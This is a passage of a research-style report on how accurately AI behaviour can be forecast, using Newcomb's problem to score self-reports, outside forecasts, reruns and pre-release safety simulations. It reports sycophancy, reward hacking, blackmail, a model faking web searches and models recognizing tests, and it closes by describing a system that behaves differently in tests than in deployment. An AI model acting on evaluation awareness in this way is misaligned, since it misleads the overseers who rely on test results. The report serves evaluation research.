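The AI predictor in Naito and Shirado's experiments didn't exist, but researchers have measured how accurate real forecasts of AI behaviour are. These forecasts may come from the system itself, another model, a person, the record of similar models, or a second run of the same model. None of this research uses Newcomb's problem, and much of it forecasts how often a model does something rather than what it will do on one occasion.

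### Self-reports and outside forecasts

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do. Seven of their nine evaluations measured accuracy on exam questions, demographic bias, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when a user objects), reward hacking (picking a higher-scoring answer that the model believes is wrong), misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are threatened. The other two used a simulated airline help desk to measure how often a model broke the airline's policy and how often it passed the customer to a human.

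Six of the 12 model entries were small and medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is one exam subject, and the measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The forecaster predicts the rate for every subject. Its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. Blandfort and Pawar averaged the scores over models and evaluations.

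| Forecast | Average correlation | Median share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model about itself, shown its own record in other conditions | +0.19 | 0.23 |
| Outside analyst, shown that record in the same way | +0.28 | 0.34 |
| Outside analyst, shown that record as one block of text | +0.30 | 0.37 |
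| Model about itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 | 0.27 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 | 0.36 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the items | +0.35 | 0.47 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 | 0.69 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of a model's record than the model did. When models saw the exact items, their answers about themselves fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave. They found no significant improvement in frontier models' self-reports, though their data can't rule out a small one.

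Models' self-reports are also biased in their own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be an average of 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections in any subject, a constant forecast that scores zero.

Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how those models had behaved. The models got better at narrow predictions of the kind they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described their old behaviour. Neal's predictor has a similar problem when announcing an accuracy figure changes people's choices.

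### The noise ceiling and differences between behaviours

Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance error. Suppose that a model's true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that asking 20 questions per subject adds random error of about the same size. Half the variance in the measured rates is then noise, and a forecaster who knew every true rate would reach a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71.

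Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for each model on each evaluation by simulating repeated measurements, and left out combinations where the ceiling was below 0.71. The self-reports captured almost none of what was attainable, so a low ceiling can't explain why they were weak.

The average behaviour of other models is a much better guide to some behaviours than to others. Its correlation with the target model's rates was +0.89 for reward hacking and +0.83 for exam accuracy, but −0.09 for breaking the airline's policy. If r is this correlation and c is the noise ceiling, then

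1 − (r/c)²

estimates how much of the reliable variation belongs to the particular model. The estimate is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and reaches about 0.97 for the airline tasks.

A model therefore had plenty to know about itself on the airline tasks, but its predictions of its own policy violations had a correlation of only +0.01 with the measured rates when it predicted from a description, and +0.11 when it predicted from the exact items. This result is less certain than the others because each correlation uses only seven conditions and the models saw only the start of what could become a long conversation.

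### Why a correlation is not a hit rate

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to forecast a single choice. The correlation between predicted and actual rates of one-boxing across situations doesn't measure how often such forecasts would be right. Suppose a model meets two equally common situations, and one-boxes 45% of the time in one and 55% of the time in the other. If a forecaster knows these rates, the correlation is 1. But the best forecast of a single choice is two-boxing in the first situation and one-boxing in the second, which gives a hit rate of only 0.55 for each choice. If the model's rates were 10% and 90%, the correlation would again be 1, but both hit rates would be 0.9.

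Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted rates are too high or too low. Predicted one-boxing rates of 1%, 2% and 3% correlate perfectly with actual rates of 30%, 60% and 90%. Someone who used these predictions to forecast the more likely choice would always forecast two-boxing and be wrong about every one-boxer.

Behaviour can be very predictable and still show no correlation with forecasts. In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the model never did the harmful thing in any test condition, so Blandfort and Pawar excluded them because there was no variation to correlate with a forecast. A forecast of "never" would have had perfect overall accuracy, but with no examples of the harmful choice, the hit rate for that choice would be unknown.

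### Predicting single answers from explanations

Some researchers do forecast single answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, usually about a person who differed in no more than two features. They made each prediction twice, once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation added.

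Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which removed 11% to 37% of their errors. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

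That seems to contradict *Strangers to Themselves*, but the tasks are different. The predictors use a model's explanation of an answer it has just given to predict its answer in a similar case. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many cases, and suggest that a model may have access to what produces a single answer without having any record of its general tendencies.

Explanations can also mislead. Between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

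Researchers also disagree about whether training gives a model an advantage in predicting itself. In 2024, Felix Binder and co-authors reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself.

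*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which a second model, trained on the same data about the target model, predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. On the tasks in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple classifier that used only a numerical representation of the prompt matched the model's predictions about itself. If these results hold more widely, an outside predictor with a good record of an AI system's behaviour can forecast it nearly as well as the system itself can.

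An outsider can also read a model's internal states before it answers. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes simple classifiers that use these states to predict whether a model will refuse a request or fail to follow a required format. The classifiers worked less well when the output was longer.

### Inferring a belief from other answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, forecast a model's decisions from its other answers about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked a model how likely an event was in three prompts and asked for a decision that depended on it in another 13.

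Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers, and interpret it as the model's degree of belief in the event. For each decision, they use the formula

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The value of α shifts the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β, which must be positive, sets how sharply its choice depends on the belief. With α at 0 and β at 2, a belief of 0.8 gives a 94% chance of acting. With β at 0.5, it gives only 67%.

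They first estimated α and β for each prompt from a set of training cases. For a new case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They scored these predictions partly by concordance. For a yes-or-no decision, concordance is the chance that a case in which the model acted had a higher predicted probability of action than one in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

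The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. Concordance limits how bad the hit rates can be, although it isn't a hit rate itself. At a concordance of 0.9, there is always some cutoff at which the two hit rates add up to at least 1.55, which gives a Youden's index of at least 0.55.

Stronger models were more predictable because they applied a more consistent rule. Smolin and Wilder posed equivalent decisions in three ways. They might tell a model to act if the probability of an event exceeds one third, tell it that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or let it bet one point to win two. An agent that maximizes its expected score should act above the same probability each time.

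Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet, and their choices depended only loosely on the inferred belief. GPT-5.6 Terra used close to the instructed threshold in every version, so a rule estimated from two versions, or from two fields, still predicted its choices in the third. In these tests, concordance stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but predictions became much less accurate for weaker models.

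For the best models, a single stated probability also had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. That probability concerned the patient or the player, not what the model would do, so this result is compatible with the weak self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar found.

These results rely on the forecaster seeing the model's other answers about the same case, and on the decision depending on one uncertain fact. In Newcomb's problem, a model's credence about what is in the opaque box isn't enough to forecast its choice, because evidential and causal agents with the same credences can choose differently. A forecaster would also need to know which decision rule the model uses.

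### Human forecasters

A model's explanations can also help people predict its behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variation, first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The explanations made their predictions more accurate.

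Explanations also raised language models' accuracy in the same kind of task, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. However, those models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

People can also predict which chatbots will show more of a trait while misjudging how strongly they will show it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. Their predictions correlated with the measurements for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, but were significantly too high or too low for 11 of them. For example, participants underestimated sycophancy. The researchers measured the traits from the model's internal activity, not its replies, so the results are only indirect evidence about behaviour.

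### Developers' forecasts before release

Developers can predict a new model's benchmark scores from older models' results and a few of the new model's own scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, the median error of these predictions was 12 points with one of the model's own scores, 7.2 with five and 3.7 with ten. The predictions are of total scores, so they don't show which questions the model will get right.

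In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked OpenAI's forecasts of a new model's behaviour against its behaviour after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they repeated the count on real conversations with the new model.

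When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before they looked at the results, though their method included an update made after the release. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change from the previous model, but it was not better on average. Rates had changed substantially in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those.

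The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Much of the error remained when they reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, even though the model and conversations then matched the real ones.

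Even a perfect forecast of this rate would be little help in predicting what happens in a particular conversation. Someone who always predicted that calculator hacking wouldn't occur would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would never identify a case of it, just as the predictor that always forecasts two-boxing never identifies a one-boxer.

Realistic simulated conversations are also harder to recognize as tests than traditional tests are. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its record on tests could be a poor guide to its later choices. OpenAI says that it has used what it learned from these simulations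 in its deployment decisions.

### Rare behaviour

A behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still be likely after release. If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, then 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such cases from much smaller samples. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce the behaviour, then used the ten highest probabilities to fit a curve showing how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They then extended the curve to larger numbers of queries.

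In tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of the tested behaviour among 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Such forecasts can still be wrong if the original sample is unusual, or if users ask different kinds of questions after release.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers to a single query. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing none. The method instead samples from an altered, less safe version of the model and weights each answer to correct for the alteration. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. A developer can use such an estimate to help decide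 whether to release a model, but not to predict when the harmful answer will appear.

### Running the same model again

A predictor can forecast an AI system's behaviour by running the same model on the same task. *Unsatz* (2026) gives results for agents that try to work out the laws of 80 artificial worlds. DeepSeek's second attempt had the same outcome as its first, solved or unsolved, in 68 worlds, and its third attempt matched the first in 70. For Gemini, the figures were 71 and 74. GPT and Claude, which were run repeatedly on a smaller set of worlds, varied more. The reported variance implies that two attempts would agree about 75% of the time.

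If a model's choices are partly random, there is a limit to how accurately reruns can predict them. When a model one-boxes 80% of the time in a given situation, a single rerun matches its actual choice 68% of the time, which is no better than Aaronson's predictor. After many reruns, the predictor would know that one-boxing is more common, and could be right 80% of the time by always forecasting it. It can't do better without information about how the random part of this particular choice will turn out.

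Rerunning an agent on one task may also be of little help in predicting how it will behave on another. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that an agent can behave the same way each time it repeats a task without following a coherent strategy across tasks.

Some of the random variation arises while the model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 produce several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. The model's decisions were generally easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning. A predictor that could copy the model partway through its deliberation should therefore do better than one that reran it from the beginning.

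## How to test whether a forecast of an AI system is accurate enough

Researchers have scored forecasts of AI behaviour by correlation, concordance and size of error, but nobody appears to have scored them against EDT's condition that J exceed K/M. The test below was constructed for this report and combines that condition with precautions from the forecasting studies.

1. Fix the two acts and the stake ratio. The acts can be the boxes themselves, with prizes in points, or a practical choice of the same form. For example, a developer might give an AI agent a large computing budget only if it forecasts that the agent will leave a small unapproved resource alone. The budget is then M, the resource is K, and leaving the resource alone corresponds to one-boxing. What matters is how much the system values each, so the test is easiest to interpret if the prompt states the payoffs and the system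 reliably follows them.
2. Choose cases that resemble those in which somebody will later use the forecasts. The system should start each case with no memory of the others, or it may learn from the earlier boxes.
3. Build the forecaster on one set of cases and test it on another. Blandfort and Pawar did this, and wrote down their main claims before scoring the second set. In the first set, models seemed to know their own behaviour better than other models' on exam accuracy and misuse of tools. In the second, the advantage was only +0.03 for exam accuracy and had become −0.11 for misuse of tools.
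4. Record each forecast and fill the box before the system chooses, and hide both from the system. A system that has seen the forecast knows what is in the box, so its choice gives it no further evidence.
5. Continue until both acts have occurred often enough to estimate both hit rates. The tester can add cases but shouldn't tell the system which act to choose, because the forecasts are about choices that the system makes for itself.
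6. Calculate a, b and J, with a 95% interval for J. The forecaster passes if the whole interval is above K/M and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided.

### A worked example

Suppose that a system makes 400 choices, with these results:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Took both boxes | 45 | 255 | 300 |

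The hit rates are 0.70 and 0.85, so J is 0.55. If the choices are independent of one another, the standard error of J is

√[a(1 − a)/100 + b(1 − b)/300] = √(0.0021 + 0.000425) = 0.050.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.45 to 0.65. The forecaster therefore passes when K/M is 0.1 and fails when it is 0.7. When K/M is 0.5, the result is undecided.

An evidential agent has to choose, and it can do so however uncertain the hit rates are, because the values it compares depend only on its expected value for each rate. If it began by treating all hit rates as equally likely, this record would give it a J of about 0.54, and EDT would recommend one-boxing at a stake ratio of 0.5. The interval is for a tester who wants to claim that the forecaster is accurate enough. A mistake near the threshold also loses the agent little money. If M is $10,000, K is $5,000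 and J is really 0.45, one-boxing costs it $500 on average.

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the 100 one-box choices. Another 200 one-box choices would narrow the margin of error from 0.10 to about 0.07, while another 200 two-box choices would barely change it.

The interval is too narrow if the choices aren't independent. Suppose the tester ran 80 prompts five times each, and neither the choice nor the forecast ever varied between runs of the same prompt. The tester would have only 20 independent one-box observations and 60 independent two-box observations, and the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.77.

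### How many trials the test needs

Suppose the tester collects n choices of each kind. The margin of error equals the gap between J and K/M when

n = 3.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (J − K/M)².

| Stake ratio | Hit rates | J | Trials needed per act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.501 and 0.501 | 0.002 | 1,920,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 and 0.51 | 0.02 | 5,300 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 185 |
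| 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 520 |

At the standard stakes, a forecaster with a true J of 0.002 would pass a test of about two million trials per act only about half the time, because the estimate of J is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. An 80% chance of passing takes about 3.9 million trials per act.

The low threshold therefore makes EDT's condition easy to meet, but the condition is hard to verify when the forecaster is barely better than a coin flip. The earlier predictor that filled the box for every one-boxer and 998 of every 1,000 two-boxers has the same J, but testing it takes only about 7,700 trials per act because hit rates close to 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample.

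### Accuracy that comes from the prompt

A forecaster can pass the test and still give an evidential system no reason to one-box. Suppose that 115 of the 400 prompts in the example presented the problem as a game show and 285 presented it as a business deal. The forecaster predicted one-boxing for every game show and two-boxing for every deal:

| | One-box choices | Two-box choices |
|---|---|---|
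| Game show, always forecast as one-boxing | 70 | 45 |
| Business deal, always forecast as two-boxing | 30 | 255 |

These are the same 400 results as before, with a J of 0.55, but the system can read its own prompt. If it also knows the forecaster's rule, its choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast. It knows that the box is full in a game show and empty in a deal, and J is zero within each story. If it doesn't know which story goes with which forecast, its choice may still be evidence, as it was for Neal's participants who knew their category but not how its members chose.

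The tester can check for this by grouping trials in which the system had the same information, including its instructions, the documents and tools available to it, and the conversation so far. The simplest way is to run one prompt many times. To succeed within such a group, the forecaster needs information the system can't use, such as a measurement of the model's internal states.

Suppose that in 100 runs of one prompt, the forecaster correctly predicts 26 of 40 one-box choices and 39 of 60 two-box choices. J is then 0.30, with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.49, so the forecaster just passes at a stake ratio of 0.1. If ten prompts gave the same results, the interval for their average J would narrow to between 0.24 and 0.36. But J can differ between prompts in ways the average doesn't show. If J were 0.60 for half the prompts and zero for the rest, the average would still be 0.30, but EDT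 would recommend two-boxing on the prompts where J is zero.

A quicker check is to shuffle the forecasts among runs of the same prompt and recalculate the overall J. If J stays the same, all the accuracy came from the prompts. In the example with two stories, every forecast within a story is identical, so shuffling leaves J at 0.55.

The tester also has to decide whether to group runs by what the system knows before or after it reasons, because a model can read its own reasoning before it answers. To test whether the tickle defence applies, the tester could use Smolin and Wilder's method of sampling several answers after the same reasoning, and treat those runs as one group. If J is high among runs of the same prompt but zero among runs with the same reasoning, the forecaster predicts the reasoning and nothing beyond it. The choice is then evidence about the forecast for a system that has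 just read the prompt, but not for one that has finished reasoning and knows how the forecaster works.

### Sampling noise and self-knowledge

Language models usually choose each word at random, according to a set of probabilities, so a model may one-box in 80% of runs of the same prompt. If the model knows this figure, the forecaster responds only to the figure, and independent sampling noise determines the choice in each run, then that choice is no evidence about the forecast, as with the earlier agents that randomize.

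The policy-reading predictor that Aryal and colleagues used has a J of zero in a record where the agent's policy stays fixed. If its accuracy is 0.9 and the agent one-boxes 80% of the time, it forecasts one-boxing in 74% of episodes, whichever act the agent draws. The hit rates for one-boxing and two-boxing are then 0.74 and 0.26, which sum to 1, so J is zero. To find the J that matters to an agent choosing its policy, the tester has to vary that policy. If the agent one-boxes 20% of the time instead, the predictor forecasts one-boxing in 26% of episodes. The forecast rate falls by 0.48 when the one-boxing rate falls by 0.60, so J for this agent is 0.48/0.60, or 0.8.

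A test on one model can also make the opposite error and miss evidence that the model has. Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people in a sample chose. One hit rate is 1 and the other is 0, so J in the record is zero. But a participant who knows only that 80% of people choose alike, and has no idea which option they choose, should treat its own choice as a sign of the majority's. Its credence in a full box is 0.8 if it one-boxes and 0.2 if it two-boxes, for a J of 0.6.

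A forecaster that makes one forecast per AI model is in the same position. Suppose that some models one-box 80% of the time and always find the box full, while others one-box 20% of the time and always find it empty. Let k be a model's credence, before it chooses, that it is of the first kind. Its credence that the box is full is then 0.8k/[0.8k + 0.2(1 − k)] if it one-boxes and 0.2k/[0.2k + 0.8(1 − k)] if it two-boxes.

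| Credence that it mostly one-boxes | Full box, given one-boxing | Full box, given two-boxing | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.692 | 0.281 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.036 |
| 0.999 | 0.9997 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A test on this system alone would give a J of zero in every row. To estimate the J in the first row, the tester would have to test equal numbers of both kinds of model. In general, the test should include each model in proportion to the system's credence that it is that model.

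At the standard stakes, EDT recommends one-boxing even to a system that is 99.9% sure of its own tendency. At a stake ratio of 0.1, being about 97% sure is enough to change the advice to two-boxing. The weak self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar found suggest that current models don't know their own rates nearly this well, so their choices could still give them evidence about those rates. But a model that is mistakenly certain that it always one-boxes gets no such evidence from choosing to one-box. EDT's advice depends on the system's credences, so a tester should measure how confident the system is about its own tendency as well as whether it is right.

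### Reruns of the same model

A forecaster who runs the same model once on the same prompt and copies its choice can produce a forecast that often matches the real choice but has a J of zero. If the model one-boxes 80% of the time, an independent rerun also one-boxes 80% of the time, whatever the real run does. The hit rate is therefore 0.8 when the real run one-boxes and 0.2 when it two-boxes.

Over many prompts, reruns do better because they pick up differences between the prompts. If p is the chance of one-boxing on a given prompt and t is its average over all prompts, then

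J = variance of p / [t(1 − t)].

If the system's rate is 0.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half, the variance is 0.09 and J is 0.36. Taking the majority of many reruns raises J to 0.6. All of this accuracy comes from differences between the prompts, so a system that knows its rate on the current prompt can discount that accuracy.

Reruns can provide evidence beyond the prompt if they also copy the system's random draws. Neal points out that if an AI participant's surroundings are also artificial, a predictor could run an exact duplicate on a faster computer and know the choice before the participant "enters" the room. J would then be 1 even among runs of a single prompt, and a system that knew it one-boxed 80% of the time would still learn about the box's contents from its choice. A tester can measure how much copying the draws matters by running the same prompts with matched and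 unmatched draws.

Neal doesn't assume that the right choice in this case is the same for an AI as for a human. Whether it is may depend on questions that don't arise with human participants, such as whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one. Testers can use the procedure to establish that the forecaster is accurate without answering these questions.

### Announcing the forecaster's record

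EDT's condition concerns systems that know the forecaster's record, so the tester has to tell the systems the record before measuring the hit rates. Hearing the record may change their choices, as it may with people. The tester should therefore repeat the test, adjusting the announced hit rates until they match the measured ones, and use only the J from the last round.

This adjustment is easier with AI systems than with the human participants Neal had in mind. He needs new people for each round, but a tester can restart a model with no memory of earlier rounds and give different announcements to copies of it. The tester can also run the same prompts with and without the announcement to see how much of any change the announcement caused.

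Announcing individual forecasts after each choice is riskier, because a system that remembers them may learn to choose whatever has paid before, as some participants did in Naito and Shirado's five-round study. A tester who wants to give feedback should wait until after the last trial.

### From tests to deployment

A forecaster that passes in testing may fail in deployment because the system chooses differently there. Suppose that in 10% of deployed cases, regardless of the forecast, the system in the worked example makes the opposite choice from the one it would have made in the test. J then falls from 0.55 to 0.39, and if this happens in 30% of cases, J falls to 0.17. The forecaster still meets the condition at a stake ratio of 0.1, but at 0.5, where the test result was undecided, it fails even with the 10% change.

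Such changes are a practical concern because models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts and asked which was which. The models' concordance scores, where guessing would score 0.5, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed-source models, the newest from each developer did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could also tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal states of each of the six models studied, with scores above 0.7.

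Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, which doesn't show that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Other evidence suggests that some do. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which Apollo Research observed it scheming. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed how models behaved on safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with this awareness. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect such awareness, so the frontier models that almost never misbehaved in their tests may have recognized that they were being tested.

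Results may not transfer even between similar tests. Blandfort and Pawar generated scenarios similar to those in their nine evaluations, measured each model's behaviour in them, and used the results to predict its behaviour in the originals. The correlation averaged only +0.14, though it was +0.56 for acts such as blackmail. Giving the scenario generator the original test items lowered the overall average to +0.11. A tester therefore can't assume that a forecaster will be as accurate on real choices as on similar invented Newcomb problems.

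Building the test from real conversations should help, because models recognize such tests less easily. Williams and colleagues argue that if the conversations are representative, finding misbehaviour mostly requires simulating enough of them and using a sensitive enough detection method. But these conversations still contain text from an earlier model. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude models looked less like tests than those written by GPT or Gemini models, whichever model was judging. The difference persisted when they removed up to nine messages from the end of a conversation and had the judging model rewrite them.

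Outside researchers usually lack access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations can be used instead.

A tester can check a set of test cases by mixing them with real ones and asking the system to tell them apart. The wording of the question matters. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could leave another close to guessing, so they chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. One asks whether the conversation seems to have "emerged naturally". If the system's score stays close to 0.5 with well-chosen questions, it has less opportunity to behave differently in the test.

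Even a system that can't recognize tests may behave differently when it runs for longer or meets new situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and then restored access.

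The final check is to keep recording forecasts after release and recalculate J from the system's real choices. This can be slow if one act is rare. If the system one-boxes in 1% of deployed cases, it takes about 10,000 cases to collect 100 one-box choices. Until then, the tester's estimate of the deployed hit rate is much less precise for one-box choices than for two-box choices.

### If the system follows causal decision theory

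A system that follows CDT and is sure that the box is already sealed takes both boxes in every trial, so the tester has no one-box choices from which to estimate a and J. The tester could get some by replacing the system's choices with random ones after the forecasts are sealed. But J should then be zero however skilled the forecaster is, because the random choices are unrelated to anything the forecaster studied. A J clearly above zero would mean that the final act was somehow affecting the box's contents. Random replacement therefore tests CDT's assumption that the act has no such effect, but it can't measure how much evidence the system's own choice gives about the contents, which is what EDT relies on.

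To find out which theory a system follows, the tester can tell it the forecaster's record and vary the stakes. If the system accepts that a J of 0.55 applies to it, EDT recommends taking one box at a stake ratio of 0.1 and both boxes at 0.7, while CDT recommends taking both boxes at either ratio.

This comparison fails if a causal system suspects that its choice in a test will determine a later forecast. Suppose a single test run decides whether the box is full for a deployed copy of the system, and the system values the copy's winnings as much as its own. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as it can with a predictor that simulates the agent, when the system's credence that it is the test run is above K/(M + K), or about 0.09 at a stake ratio of 0.1. If the forecast depends on hundreds of runs, a single choice rarely changes it, so the causal reason to one-box is much weaker.

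A system that follows causal decision theory and can recognize tests would then one-box in the test and two-box in deployment. The forecaster would predict one-boxing and fill the box, and the deployed system would take both M and K.
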